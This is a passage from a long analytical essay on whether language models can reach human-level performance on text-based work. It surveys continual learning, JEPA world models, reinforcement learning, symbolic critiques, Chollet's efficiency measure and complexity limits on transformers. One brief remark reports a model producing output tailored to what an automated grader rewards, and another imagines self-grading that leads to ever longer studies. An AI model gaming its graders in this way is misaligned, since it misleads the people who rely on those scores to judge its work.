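Lasting memory or learning is the only item on every list. This agreement is weaker than it looks, partly because these people read one another and partly because they don't all mean the same thing. *A Definition of AGI* mostly tests whether a system can recall facts and instructions from an earlier day, such as a grocery list or a reporting format, which a good notes file could hold. Patel wants a worker who gets better with practice, so a system with excellent notes might earn all 10 of the paper's points for storage and still not meet his standard.

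Original research is now a much weaker example of a missing ability. Within six months of Vinyals's remark, OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics, and Alpöge and Claude had announced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof stands, it is hard to deny that it is a breakthrough, at least in mathematics. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what changed in the models, but no one has announced a new component for making discoveries. This is some evidence for the sufficiency view, since an ability that looked like it needed a new component seems to have come from improving existing methods.

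### Whether the gaps are few and separable

Patel himself gives a good reason to doubt that the list is short. He says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Researchers had expected general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning to be enough, but each time the models turned out to lack something else. He expects that by 2030 the companies will have made real progress on continual learning, and he will be naming something else that the models need. Todd likewise suspects that a system scoring 100 on *A Definition of AGI* would still lack abilities that are hard to test.

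The missing parts may also depend on each other. *A Definition of AGI* suggests that long-term memory could be a module, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the main network stays fixed. But the paper also calls its ten abilities deeply interdependent, and the two most common entries in the table illustrate why. To learn from experience without a teacher, a system has to judge whether its work was good. If the model that wrote Mollick's 182-page study had graded itself and learned from the grades, it might well have learned to write even longer studies. Lasting learning could make such a model worse until it also became a better judge of its work.

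Supporters of the sufficiency view reply that longer context windows and written notes will close the gaps. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "contortions" and argues that they are expensive and fail once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. Some supporters would therefore also update the model's weights with existing methods. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, told Patel that developers could add a training run on recent work every week, then every day, and that a more elegant method would follow.

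The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also replying to Patel, said that ordinary reinforcement learning already resembles the way people learn on the job. He sees the models' weaknesses in judging their own work and learning from few examples as differences of degree, and both abilities are improving. He thinks simple further training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and he doubts that models need to learn as efficiently as people. By his estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, while a training run of 10^27 uses over 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as efficiently as the best people, with the same amount of computation, would therefore soon far surpass them. Matching a professional might require much less efficient learning, because developers can compensate with more data and computation.

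LeCun and others who hold the different-system view think the gaps share a cause that patches won't fix. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel about continual learning. But in his interview with Patel, Sutskever described a broader fault, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This weakness could explain why models need so many examples, why developers train them separately for so many skills, and why a lesson from one task may not help with the next. Whether a fix would count as an added part depends on whether developers could attach it to an already trained transformer.

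These replies imply different results for a simple experiment. Suppose a law firm has two copies of an AI system draft its letters for six months while a partner corrects every draft. Both copies keep notes and old letters, but one has frozen weights and the other updates its weights from the corrections. If context and notes are enough, the frozen copy should need fewer corrections each month and end up about as good as a new colleague. If continual learning is a separate missing part, the frozen copy should pick up the firm's facts and preferences and then level off, while the other keeps improving. If the models have a deeper fault in how they learn, both copies should need far more corrections than the colleague, and their experience with letters should help them little with contracts.

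If the copy that updates its weights performed poorly, the result would be hard to interpret, because the updating method might be a bad one. The missing-parts view is therefore difficult to refute, since its supporters can always say that nobody has found the right part yet.

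## The case that a different kind of system is needed

People who think a different kind of system is needed believe the problem is what a language model learns from or how it learns, but they disagree on a replacement. Yann LeCun wants systems that learn mainly by watching the world, Rich Sutton and David Silver want systems that learn by acting, and Gary Marcus and François Chollet want systems that work with explicit rules or programs. Most of their arguments are about intelligence in general, so readers have to work out what each argument implies for text-based tasks.

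### How much of the world is in text

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award and ran AI research at Meta until late 2025. He then founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative to language models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

His best-known argument is about the amount of data. In a February 2026 speech, reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he estimated that the public text on the internet amounts to about 10^14 bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. He concluded that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language*, had already argued that a system trained only on words would never understand as people do. In The Decoder's summary of their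 reasoning, language holds only a small part of human knowledge, and much of the rest isn't in symbols of any kind. If they are right, a model should sound competent on almost any topic and still make mistakes that nobody with experience of the world would make.

LeCun's comparison in bytes is weak evidence about text-based tasks. If a child is awake for 12 hours a day, 10^14 bytes in four years comes to about 1.6 million bytes a second, and most of them repeat what the child saw a moment earlier. Text carries far more information per byte. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 120,000 years to get through 10^14 bytes, so a model can be trained on far more writing about tax law than any tax lawyer has read. People who are blind from birth also become lawyers and programmers without the visual data LeCun counts. But they learn by touching, hearing and acting,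 so their success doesn't show that text alone is enough.

In the same speech, LeCun conceded that language models are strong in code, mathematics and law, where language supports reasoning. In June he told an audience that better language models could be one path to more intelligent systems, though a slow one. He has also said that systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). That is a good reason to distrust a first impression of a model's work, but it matters less if professionals compare the work with a colleague's without knowing which is which.

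LeCun's argument about consequences bears more directly on text. He says that an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to, and that language models cannot do this. For example, someone who writes to a tax authority for a client should foresee how the authority will respond. His argument implies that language models would write good self-contained documents but do badly on tasks where each step changes the situation for the next. He adds that small errors accumulate as a model writes.

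The claim that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions is too strong, because text contains many examples of both, such as complaints with the replies they received and changes to programs with the faults that followed. A model that predicts the reply to a complaint has learned something about what complaints lead to. Models also repair software by running commands and reacting to the results, which would be hard if they could not predict any of a command's effects. A more cautious version of the argument appears in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Office workers often receive a broad goal, such as entering a new market, and break it into smaller and smaller steps. Language models are getting better at this but are often unreliable, and supporters of world models suspect that language models need a better model of cause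 and effect.

### How JEPA works

A world model, in this debate, is a part of a system that predicts how a situation will develop, including how it will respond to the system's own actions. LeCun proposes to train one with the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes. Training works as follows:

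1. The system receives two related inputs, x and y, such as one stretch of video and the next.
2. Networks called encoders turn x and y into lists of numbers, s_x and s_y. These can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a roadside tree.
3. A predictor network estimates s_y from s_x. It may also use a variable z for whatever x leaves open, such as whether an approaching car will stop. Changing z produces a range of predictions.
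4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the predicted s_y closer to the actual one.

The encoders could make step 4 trivial by turning every input into the same list, a failure known as collapse. Training therefore also has to reward lists that carry a lot of information about their inputs, and limit the information in z so that z can't supply the answer.

To plan, the system proposes a series of actions and uses the world model to predict the states they would lead to. A cost module scores how undesirable each predicted state is. The system adjusts the actions to lower the total cost, carries out the first one, observes the result and plans again. LeCun would also stack JEPAs, so that an upper level plans in broad steps and a lower level fills in the details. For example, the upper level might plan a product launch and the lower level a single email.

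The results so far come mostly from the physical world. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that a system trained on internet video needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to learn to plan how to grasp objects in unfamiliar places, provided it was given intermediate goals. That is impressively little practice, but it doesn't show how well such a system would handle text-based tasks, such as resolving a contract dispute.

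World models don't automatically give good judgement about consequences either. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what happened can't by itself determine what a different action would have led to under the same hidden conditions. An adviser faces this kind of question when a client leaves and she wonders whether a lower fee would have kept him. The paper's correction raises the share of variation explained from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent in four simulators, all of physical systems.

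Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, tried a direct version of JEPA on text, and it collapsed. They trained it to minimise the squared distance between predicted and actual lists. The best prediction is then the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

g* = Σ p(s | context) × h(s),

where h(s) is the list for completion s. Suppose a sentence reads "The hearing is on ___", and Monday and Friday are equally likely. The best prediction lies halfway between their lists and may represent neither day. A language model avoids the problem by giving each day a probability of one half. The JEPA encoder can lower its error by making the lists for Monday and Friday more alike, but then it loses a distinction that a lawyer's secretary certainly needs.

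In the experiment, a version trained on 100,000 images stayed stable, while the version trained on 100,000 sentences lost such distinctions and did poorly on other tasks. Dinh and Vo repeated the text training five times, each with a new sample of 100,000 sentences, and saw the same pattern every time. The experiment was tiny by the standards of language models, and its predictor lacked z, the variable LeCun's design uses to represent several possible outcomes. Dinh and Vo think other predictive methods might work for text.

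LeCun said in February that generative methods work for language because language is discrete, and that they fail on continuous, noisy data. His design, JEPA, therefore solves a problem that text mostly doesn't have. Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *ER-JEPA* (2026) builds on LLM-JEPA, a method that adds a JEPA objective to next-token prediction. If such a combination worked best, JEPA would be an addition to a language model, and it could still be true that language models with a few added components can reach human-level performance on text-based tasks.

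### The teenager who learns to drive

LeCun answered the claim of superintelligence on 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The day before LeCun's reply, the groups behind Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and its mathematical library had certified both the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

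LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics. In a post quoted by NDTV (2026), he compared the 20 hours a teenager needs to learn to drive with the billions of hours of driving data that companies already have, and added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. He had also made the comparison with teenage drivers in 2022. The reasoning is that people learn new skills quickly because they already understand how the world works, so a machine that needs so much practice must lack this understanding.

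One reader replied that the teenager has had 17 years of training. That is true, but it partly supports LeCun's argument, because almost none of those years were spent on driving lessons, and he wants machines that can apply general experience in the same way. Another reader pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying customers. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles (according to Transformer), which is many human lifetimes of driving.

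The driving example implies very little about work done in text. A model can draft a pension plan without being able to drive, just as a pension lawyer can. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse, notes that people have repeatedly misjudged which problems are hard for machines, and that many once expected self-driving cars to arrive before programs that could write fiction. A model's inability to drive is therefore poor evidence that it will fail at office work. For the same reason, proving the Riemann hypothesis would be poor evidence that a model can run a complaints department.

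LeCun's point about practice also applies to text-based work. A new paralegal may need 20 hours to learn how a firm handles its cases, and the firm may have only a few dozen examples to show her. A model that needed thousands would be useless there. But pretraining gives the model prior experience, like the 17 years in LeCun's example, and it can learn a good deal from examples in its context window. It is unclear whether it can learn and retain enough from them to match the paralegal.

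LeCun could accept the claim about text without changing his view of intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), he and his co-authors question whether people are truly general and call AGI a flawed concept. They propose aiming for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important. By that standard, matching professionals on text-based tasks would be one more specialised achievement.

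### Imitation and consequences

Rich Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. They argue that a system trained to imitate people can't learn from consequences and will struggle to go beyond what people already know. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what people would write next. It never acts, so it gets no feedback on whether what they wrote was right, and it has no goal beyond predicting the text.

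On this view, a model that imitates people will write the kind of sales email that salespeople usually write. A system that learned from consequences would send a thousand emails, see which ones brought in customers, and change its approach. Silver's team had shown how well this can work in games. Their AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, began with only the rules, practised against itself and became stronger than programs that had studied human games.

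The obvious reply is that today's models do more than imitate. Reinforcement learning after pretraining gives them a goal and changes their weights according to their successes and failures. When a model writes a program and the tests fail, the failure is a real consequence of what the model did. The mathematical results of 2026 are also evidence against the idea that models can't exceed the level of human writers.

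Sutton and Silver can answer that the score often comes from someone who only reads the output, as when a grader approves a cake recipe without baking the cake. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra was good at producing what an automated grader would reward, which is the sort of fault one would expect from such scoring. The argument is therefore weak for code with good tests, and much stronger for business advice whose effects take a year to appear.

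Imitation is also more useful in text-based work than in Go. A contract has to use terms that courts recognise, and a condolence letter has to follow customs that no score defines. A system that learned only by trial and error would have to discover these conventions as well as the English language. Starting from human text saves an enormous amount of practice, even if a better system would eventually have to stop relying on that text.

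### Rules that hold for every case

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail on others. He thinks they need explicit symbolic operations, meaning rules with variables, such as "return whatever number you receive".

As an example of the problem, Skalse's essay describes a simple network in which every input connects to every output. The network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only on odd ones. The last digit of an odd binary number is always 1, so the network can get every training example right by always writing 1 at the end. Given 0110 (6), it may then return 0111 (7), whereas a person would have understood the rule after a few examples. Learning to copy the other digits doesn't help the network copy the last one, because each output has its own weights.

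If language models have the same weakness, we would expect them to apply a refund policy correctly to ordinary orders but misapply it to an unusual one that a clerk would find just as easy. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes this kind of pattern, in which models excel at some problems and fail surprisingly at similar ones, whereas a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at related tasks.

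However, a transformer differs from the network in the example. It uses the same weights at every position in the text, and its attention can copy any token from one place to another. Skalse mentions that some researchers think this avoids the limitation. A model can also write and run a program that contains variables. Marcus counts such tools as symbolic parts, so he can treat their success as support for his view. But the claim about text allows a model to use tools, so this is a dispute about who deserves the credit.

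Skalse also revives an argument that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made about the brain. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one. Fodor concluded that thoughts must have parts that combine by rules, as sentences do. Neural networks don't obviously store information this way. One commenter objected that digital computers produce exact symbols from continuous electric currents, so networks could do something similar. Skalse agreed that they could in principle, but doubted that training would find such a solution.

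### Lookup tables and ladders

Skalse's most useful response to the prediction argument is that we can't infer whether a method will ever be useful from the fact that it would eventually reach perfect prediction. Suppose a program stores every passage it has seen with the word that followed, and predicts by looking passages up. With enough text and storage, its loss would fall to the entropy of text. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible passages of only 20 tokens, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

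Whether a method can reach a goal depends on how quickly it improves. Skalse compares arguing from steady improvement alone to planning to reach the moon by building taller ladders. He also points out that a method can solve part of a problem and then stop improving. For example, decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, can correctly label 45 per cent of the pictures in a standard collection, but nobody can get them to 99 per cent.

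This objection is sound against the version of the sufficiency view that relies on perfect prediction, but weaker against one that relies on what models have done at a cost companies could pay. Much of Skalse's evidence also comes from GPT-3, which could play chess but couldn't get through a small maze described in words. He took this as a sign of memorisation, but GPT-3's failure is weak evidence about a model like GPT-6 Astra, which taught itself unfamiliar puzzle games. Skalse was collecting arguments and didn't think any of them strongly refuted the scaling view.

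### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because anyone can buy skill with enough practice. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out the averages over tasks and ways of learning them, his measure is roughly

intelligence ∝ D / (P + E),

where D is how far the task differs from what the system has already met, P is the relevant knowledge built into it, and E is its experience. Suppose two translators become equally good at a new kind of document, one after 50 hours of practice and the other after 500. If they began with the same negligible knowledge of it, the first is ten times as intelligent on this task.

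Chollet's measure of intelligence adjusts for experience, and a language model has so much of it that the model could match professionals on a task and still score very low. He infers that skill at familiar tasks is weak evidence of skill at unfamiliar ones, which he designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to test. On this view, models doing text-based work should do well on standard forms and badly on a case created by a very recent change in the law.

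His alternative is program search, in which the system looks for a short program that fits a few examples and a neural network suggests which programs to try first. Skalse notes that related systems can learn to reformat text from about five examples, as Excel does when it fills in a column. One difficulty is the number of candidates, since 50 basic operations can form about 10^17 programs of ten steps. Another is that there may be no short program for deciding whether a letter sounds rude.

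The definition alone doesn't challenge the claim about text, because an employer who needs a translation cares about its quality and cost, regardless of the practice behind it. Chollet's prediction about new cases does challenge the claim, since most professions involve some. But a reasoning model that writes a program, tests it and revises it is already doing a kind of guided program search. If this works well enough on new cases, Chollet may have been right that such a search was needed but have overestimated how different the system had to be.

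### Learning without a teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects AGI to come from an algorithm closer to the brain's. People invented writing, mathematics and law with no earlier examples to copy. Byrnes infers that the brain has a powerful learning algorithm, guided by inborn signals similar to rewards, which builds up knowledge from a person's own experience. Language models learn from text that records what people have already worked out, so he expects them to fall short on tasks that require developing a new body of understanding over months or years.

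This is a plausible account of what a whole civilisation can do, but human-level performance on text-based tasks requires less. A typical accountant learned accounting from teachers and books and adapted it to her clients, without having to invent it. Some evidence also counts against the prediction itself. Alpöge says he directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. That looks like new understanding, although a person chose the direction and a program could check the result.

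Byrnes's argument is harder to answer for the part of the accountant's job that comes after her training. Ordinary methods of updating a network tend to damage what it has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Skalse thought the solution might be fairly simple but would require a new idea. If someone finds a way to update an existing transformer without this damage, Byrnes's objection would support the missing-parts view. It would support the different-system view only if the learning algorithm requires another kind of network or has to replace pretraining.

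### Which arguments apply to text

The arguments from driving, robots and cats are about physical skill, so they can be correct without affecting the claim about text. LeCun's argument about visual data is mostly of this kind, but it is relevant to written work that depends on physical common sense. For example, an insurance assessor may read a driver's account and realise that the damage is on the wrong side of the car. Giving models and assessors the same written insurance claims would test whether models can do this too.

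The arguments about consequences, unfamiliar cases, and learning from little practice do apply to text, because they don't depend on a system acting in the physical world. If the fault lies in how models learn, training them on a hundred kinds of office task should leave them nearly as weak as before on a kind they haven't practised. The missing-parts view doesn't predict this. If performance on unpractised tasks rises almost as fast as on practised ones, the main reason for wanting a different system for text-based work disappears, even if physical tasks such as driving through a snowstorm remain unsolved.

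## What a transformer can compute, with and without written steps

Some critics argue that there is mathematical proof that a transformer, or even any machine that learns from data, can't do what people do. This goes further than saying that language models learn badly, because if such a proof applied to text-based tasks, no amount of better training would help.

### One pass through the network

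A transformer produces each token with a single pass through its layers. A network with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of attention and transformation, whether its context window holds ten tokens or a hundred thousand. A longer text adds work to each round, but that work happens in parallel. The number of sequential steps per token therefore depends on the number of layers, which the developers choose before training.

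Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which takes in bits (0s and 1s) and puts out one bit. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that everything a single pass can compute lies in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input is. The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. The gates can also count, so a gate can check whether at least 40 of its inputs are 1.

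TC⁰ includes nontrivial operations such as adding, multiplying and sorting. The theorem assumes that the network stores its numbers with just enough bits to record a position in the text. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than any practical system would use, so the limit doesn't come from rounding.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. The model reads a list of swaps, such as "swap positions 1 and 3", and must immediately output each cup's final position.

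The task can be done partly in parallel. Two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement, so a circuit can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at once. A list of 1,000 swaps becomes 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. Each doubling of the list adds one round, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the input length in this way.

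The mathematician David Barrington showed in the 1980s that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A single pass therefore can't track the cups through lists of every length unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. Most specialists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P, a class that seems to be far larger. With four cups instead of five, a fixed-depth circuit can keep track of them.

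This limit is much looser in practice than it sounds. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it applies only to inputs that are long enough, and their theorem doesn't specify that length. If each round of combining took four layers, an 80-layer network could manage 20 rounds, enough for about a million swaps, so the theorem wouldn't explain why a real model loses track after 50.

### Writing the steps down

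The task becomes easy if the model can write down the order after each swap. Starting from ABCDE, it writes CBADE after swapping positions 1 and 3, CBEDA after swapping 3 and 5, and BCEDA after swapping 1 and 2. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so the thousandth line is no harder to work out than the first. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) use partial results like these as the chain of thought for combining rearrangements. They also prove that a transformer of fixed depth can reproduce any circuit with T gates if it writes T steps.

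How much a model gains depends on how many steps it writes. Most of the following results come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023).

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | No known problem that it couldn't solve before |
| About n | The cups, and any other task that means tracking a fixed number of possible states |
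| About n² | Whether a chain of links leads from one web page to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length. It covers most of the exact calculation in office work, such as sorting records, finding the shortest route or checking that accounts add up. Finding the best possible timetable for a large school is probably outside P, but even professional schedulers settle for a good one.

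The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records the symbol the machine wrote in one step and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol written then. Attention can do all of this in one pass, so t written steps are enough to imitate t steps of the machine. An ordinary computer can in turn imitate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps, which is why the match with P is exact.

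The proof uses a simplified form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling numbers inside the network. For unlimited steps, Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that covers softmax attention, which real models use.

The amount of computation is a bigger problem than these simplifications. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² steps means writing 100 million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model that many times is probably impractical. A model with tools can instead write a ten-line program that tracks the cups, and a computer will run through a million swaps in about a second.

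Developers can also add sequential steps without adding text, by running the same layers several times before the network produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites earlier proofs that these loops can do any deterministic computation possible with the same number of written steps. When the number of steps grows only with log n, the loops can do strictly more. In the cups example, ten loops can combine 1,000 swaps in parallel, while ten written lines cover only ten swaps if the model handles them one at a time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test-Time Memory*, instead add a layer that plans several steps ahead before the network chooses a token. If developers fix the number of steps in advance, the sequential work in a pass is still bounded, though the bound is higher.

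### What unlimited memory adds

A finite context window creates another formal limit. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, observes that a model that always picks its most likely token and reads at most 4,096 tokens is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. The limit is less serious than it sounds, because a laptop is also a finite automaton, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the number of possible windows has more than 19,000 digits.

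He then removed the limit by connecting an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory, without changing its weights. The harness fetched a prompt from the memory, filled in stored values and passed it to the model. It then saved the values the model's output assigned, including the name of the next prompt, and repeated the cycle until the model output an instruction to halt. Schuurmans wrote prompts that made this loop imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given enough time and tape. The machine he chose has 15 states and two symbols, and one state ignores the symbol it reads, so the model had to answer only 29 different prompts. He tried all 29, and the model answered each one correctly. Because the model was set to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, these tests proved that the imitation would never go wrong.

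The system could in principle run any program, but that is very weak evidence of how capable its model was. Schuurmans couldn't get the model to reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else", which a new clerk would follow easily, so he had to write every prompt without an "otherwise". Other models he tried failed altogether.

Later work strengthened the formal result but made it even less informative about text-based tasks. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that the external memory is unnecessary if the model can keep generating text and reading it back. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, describe a proof from the same year that even language models with random weights can be universal in this sense. A network that has learned nothing can't do a person's job, so universality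 isn't evidence that a model will do one well.

### What training finds

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. A network trained on lists of up to 20 swaps may learn the general rule, or it may learn a shortcut that works up to 20 swaps and fails at 40. Either would get a perfect score in training. Length generalisation means succeeding on inputs longer than those seen in training. Skalse's network that copied only odd binary numbers correctly had a similar fault, because its training examples fitted both the right rule and the wrong one.

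Planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi are a common test. In that puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Futuhi and Sturtevant cite a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning models' accuracy fell to almost zero once puzzles passed a certain size, even though the prompt contained the solution method. Those models are now old, and large puzzles are laborious. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which might fill more than 100,000 tokens. But since the models had the method and couldn't carry it out, a lack of theoretical computing power clearly doesn't explain their failure.

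Futuhi and Sturtevant tried to close this gap with small transformers trained from scratch. Their harness keeps a list of instructions outside the model and gives the model one at a time. For the Tower of Hanoi, an instruction to move five disks becomes three smaller ones: move the top four to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the four on top of it. The model writes the new instructions, any moves to make, and a pointer to the next instruction. Its input never includes the rest of the list, so it stays short however long the plan becomes.

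The models solved more than 99 per cent of new problems in two puzzles, stacking blocks and sorting a pile of pancakes by flipping part of it. They averaged 92 per cent on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 1 to 15 disks. Most of the failures came from arithmetic with numbers that weren't in the training data, and the failures disappeared when the researchers handled the arithmetic separately. Another version, which kept its instructions in a stack and needed no pointers, solved puzzles with up to 20 disks. A 20-disk puzzle takes over a million moves.

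This is good evidence that training can produce weights that carry out a procedure almost without error. It is weaker evidence of length generalisation, because for blocks and pancakes the training data included problems of every size in the test. The researchers also supplied the methods and divided them into small steps, whereas much professional work comes without such a method and a model has to work out the steps itself. In the arithmetic failures, the network could have represented the general rule, since addition is well within TC⁰, but training on a limited set of numbers didn't produce it.

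### A proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no feasible method of learning from data can produce human-like cognition. It concludes that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human. The proof isn't specific to transformers, so if it were valid, it would count equally against most of the alternatives that LeCun and Sutton propose.

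They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, in ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour would look human. The program has to beat that chance by a small margin, ε(n), where n measures how complex the situations are, and Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time.

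The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. An earlier theorem shows that this is intractable, meaning that the effort explodes as the strings get longer (assuming, as most specialists do, that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution).
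2. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. If the program beats guessing, a perfect predictor must exist. If it doesn't after many attempts, there almost certainly isn't one.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast method can't exist.

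The mistake is in step 2, as *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains. At the start, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 it becomes any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method that learns how people behave doesn't have to work on arbitrary strings of bits, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves. If the method must work on every distribution that can be sampled efficiently, the theorem shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

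Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would imply that plainly learnable tasks are intractable. The proof uses no facts about people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012, or even with the task of telling dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues respond to the apparent success of AI in general by saying that anyone who finds a system human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. But the program in their theorem only has to do slightly better than chance, and language models predict what people write next far better than that, as OpenAI's perplexity figures show. This makes it hard to believe that the theorem describes the text people actually write, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about ever more complex situations.

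People can carry out complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message, whose results no learner could predict, and someone might try to repair the proof by citing them. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for these procedures, and that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the steps they write down. Nobody could learn the task from data that leave out a secret key, but that case is of no interest. He claims only that this proof fails to rule out human-level AI, not that such AI is possible. His objection is decisive, and any repair would first need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

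### Which impossibility arguments survive

The limit on a single pass applies only to what a model computes without writing anything down. It could matter when a model has to grade an essay with a single token, or when it chooses each word of a draft. The limit doesn't imply that a model with room to write out its steps, or with a computer to run its programs, is unable to do a text-based task. No computer can solve certain problems, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever stop, but jobs such as accounting don't require solving them.

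Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any network as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and developers rely on parallel computation to train very large models. Written steps get around these limits, but they are slow because the model has to produce them one after another. This also slows reinforcement learning, since the model has to write out every attempt before anyone can score it.

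A forum essay, *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, suggests that this leaves sceptics with a better argument. It describes an imaginary world in which companies are excited about machines that sort lists by inserting each item into its place. A sceptic who says the machines will never sort a million items is wrong, because the method works for lists of any length. But it takes more than ten thousand times as many steps as a good method on a list that long, so a sceptic who said the machines would become too expensive might well be right. Language models, like Skalse's lookup table, might be able to do any given task in principle but not at a reasonable price.

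One commenter replied that the models don't have to be efficient, only to beat people at a price users will pay. That is the right standard for text-based tasks. If a model needs a million tokens of reasoning to draft a contract, it matters whether those tokens cost more than a lawyer's time, which we can't determine from theorems about circuits.

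## How much of the performance comes from the added parts

A model's score and running cost both depend partly on the software around it, called a harness. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's puzzle tests, gives an example from September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It had GPT-6 Astra play the same games through two harnesses, at maximum reasoning effort both times. Astra scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 with one harness and 98.6 per cent for about $17,000 with the other.

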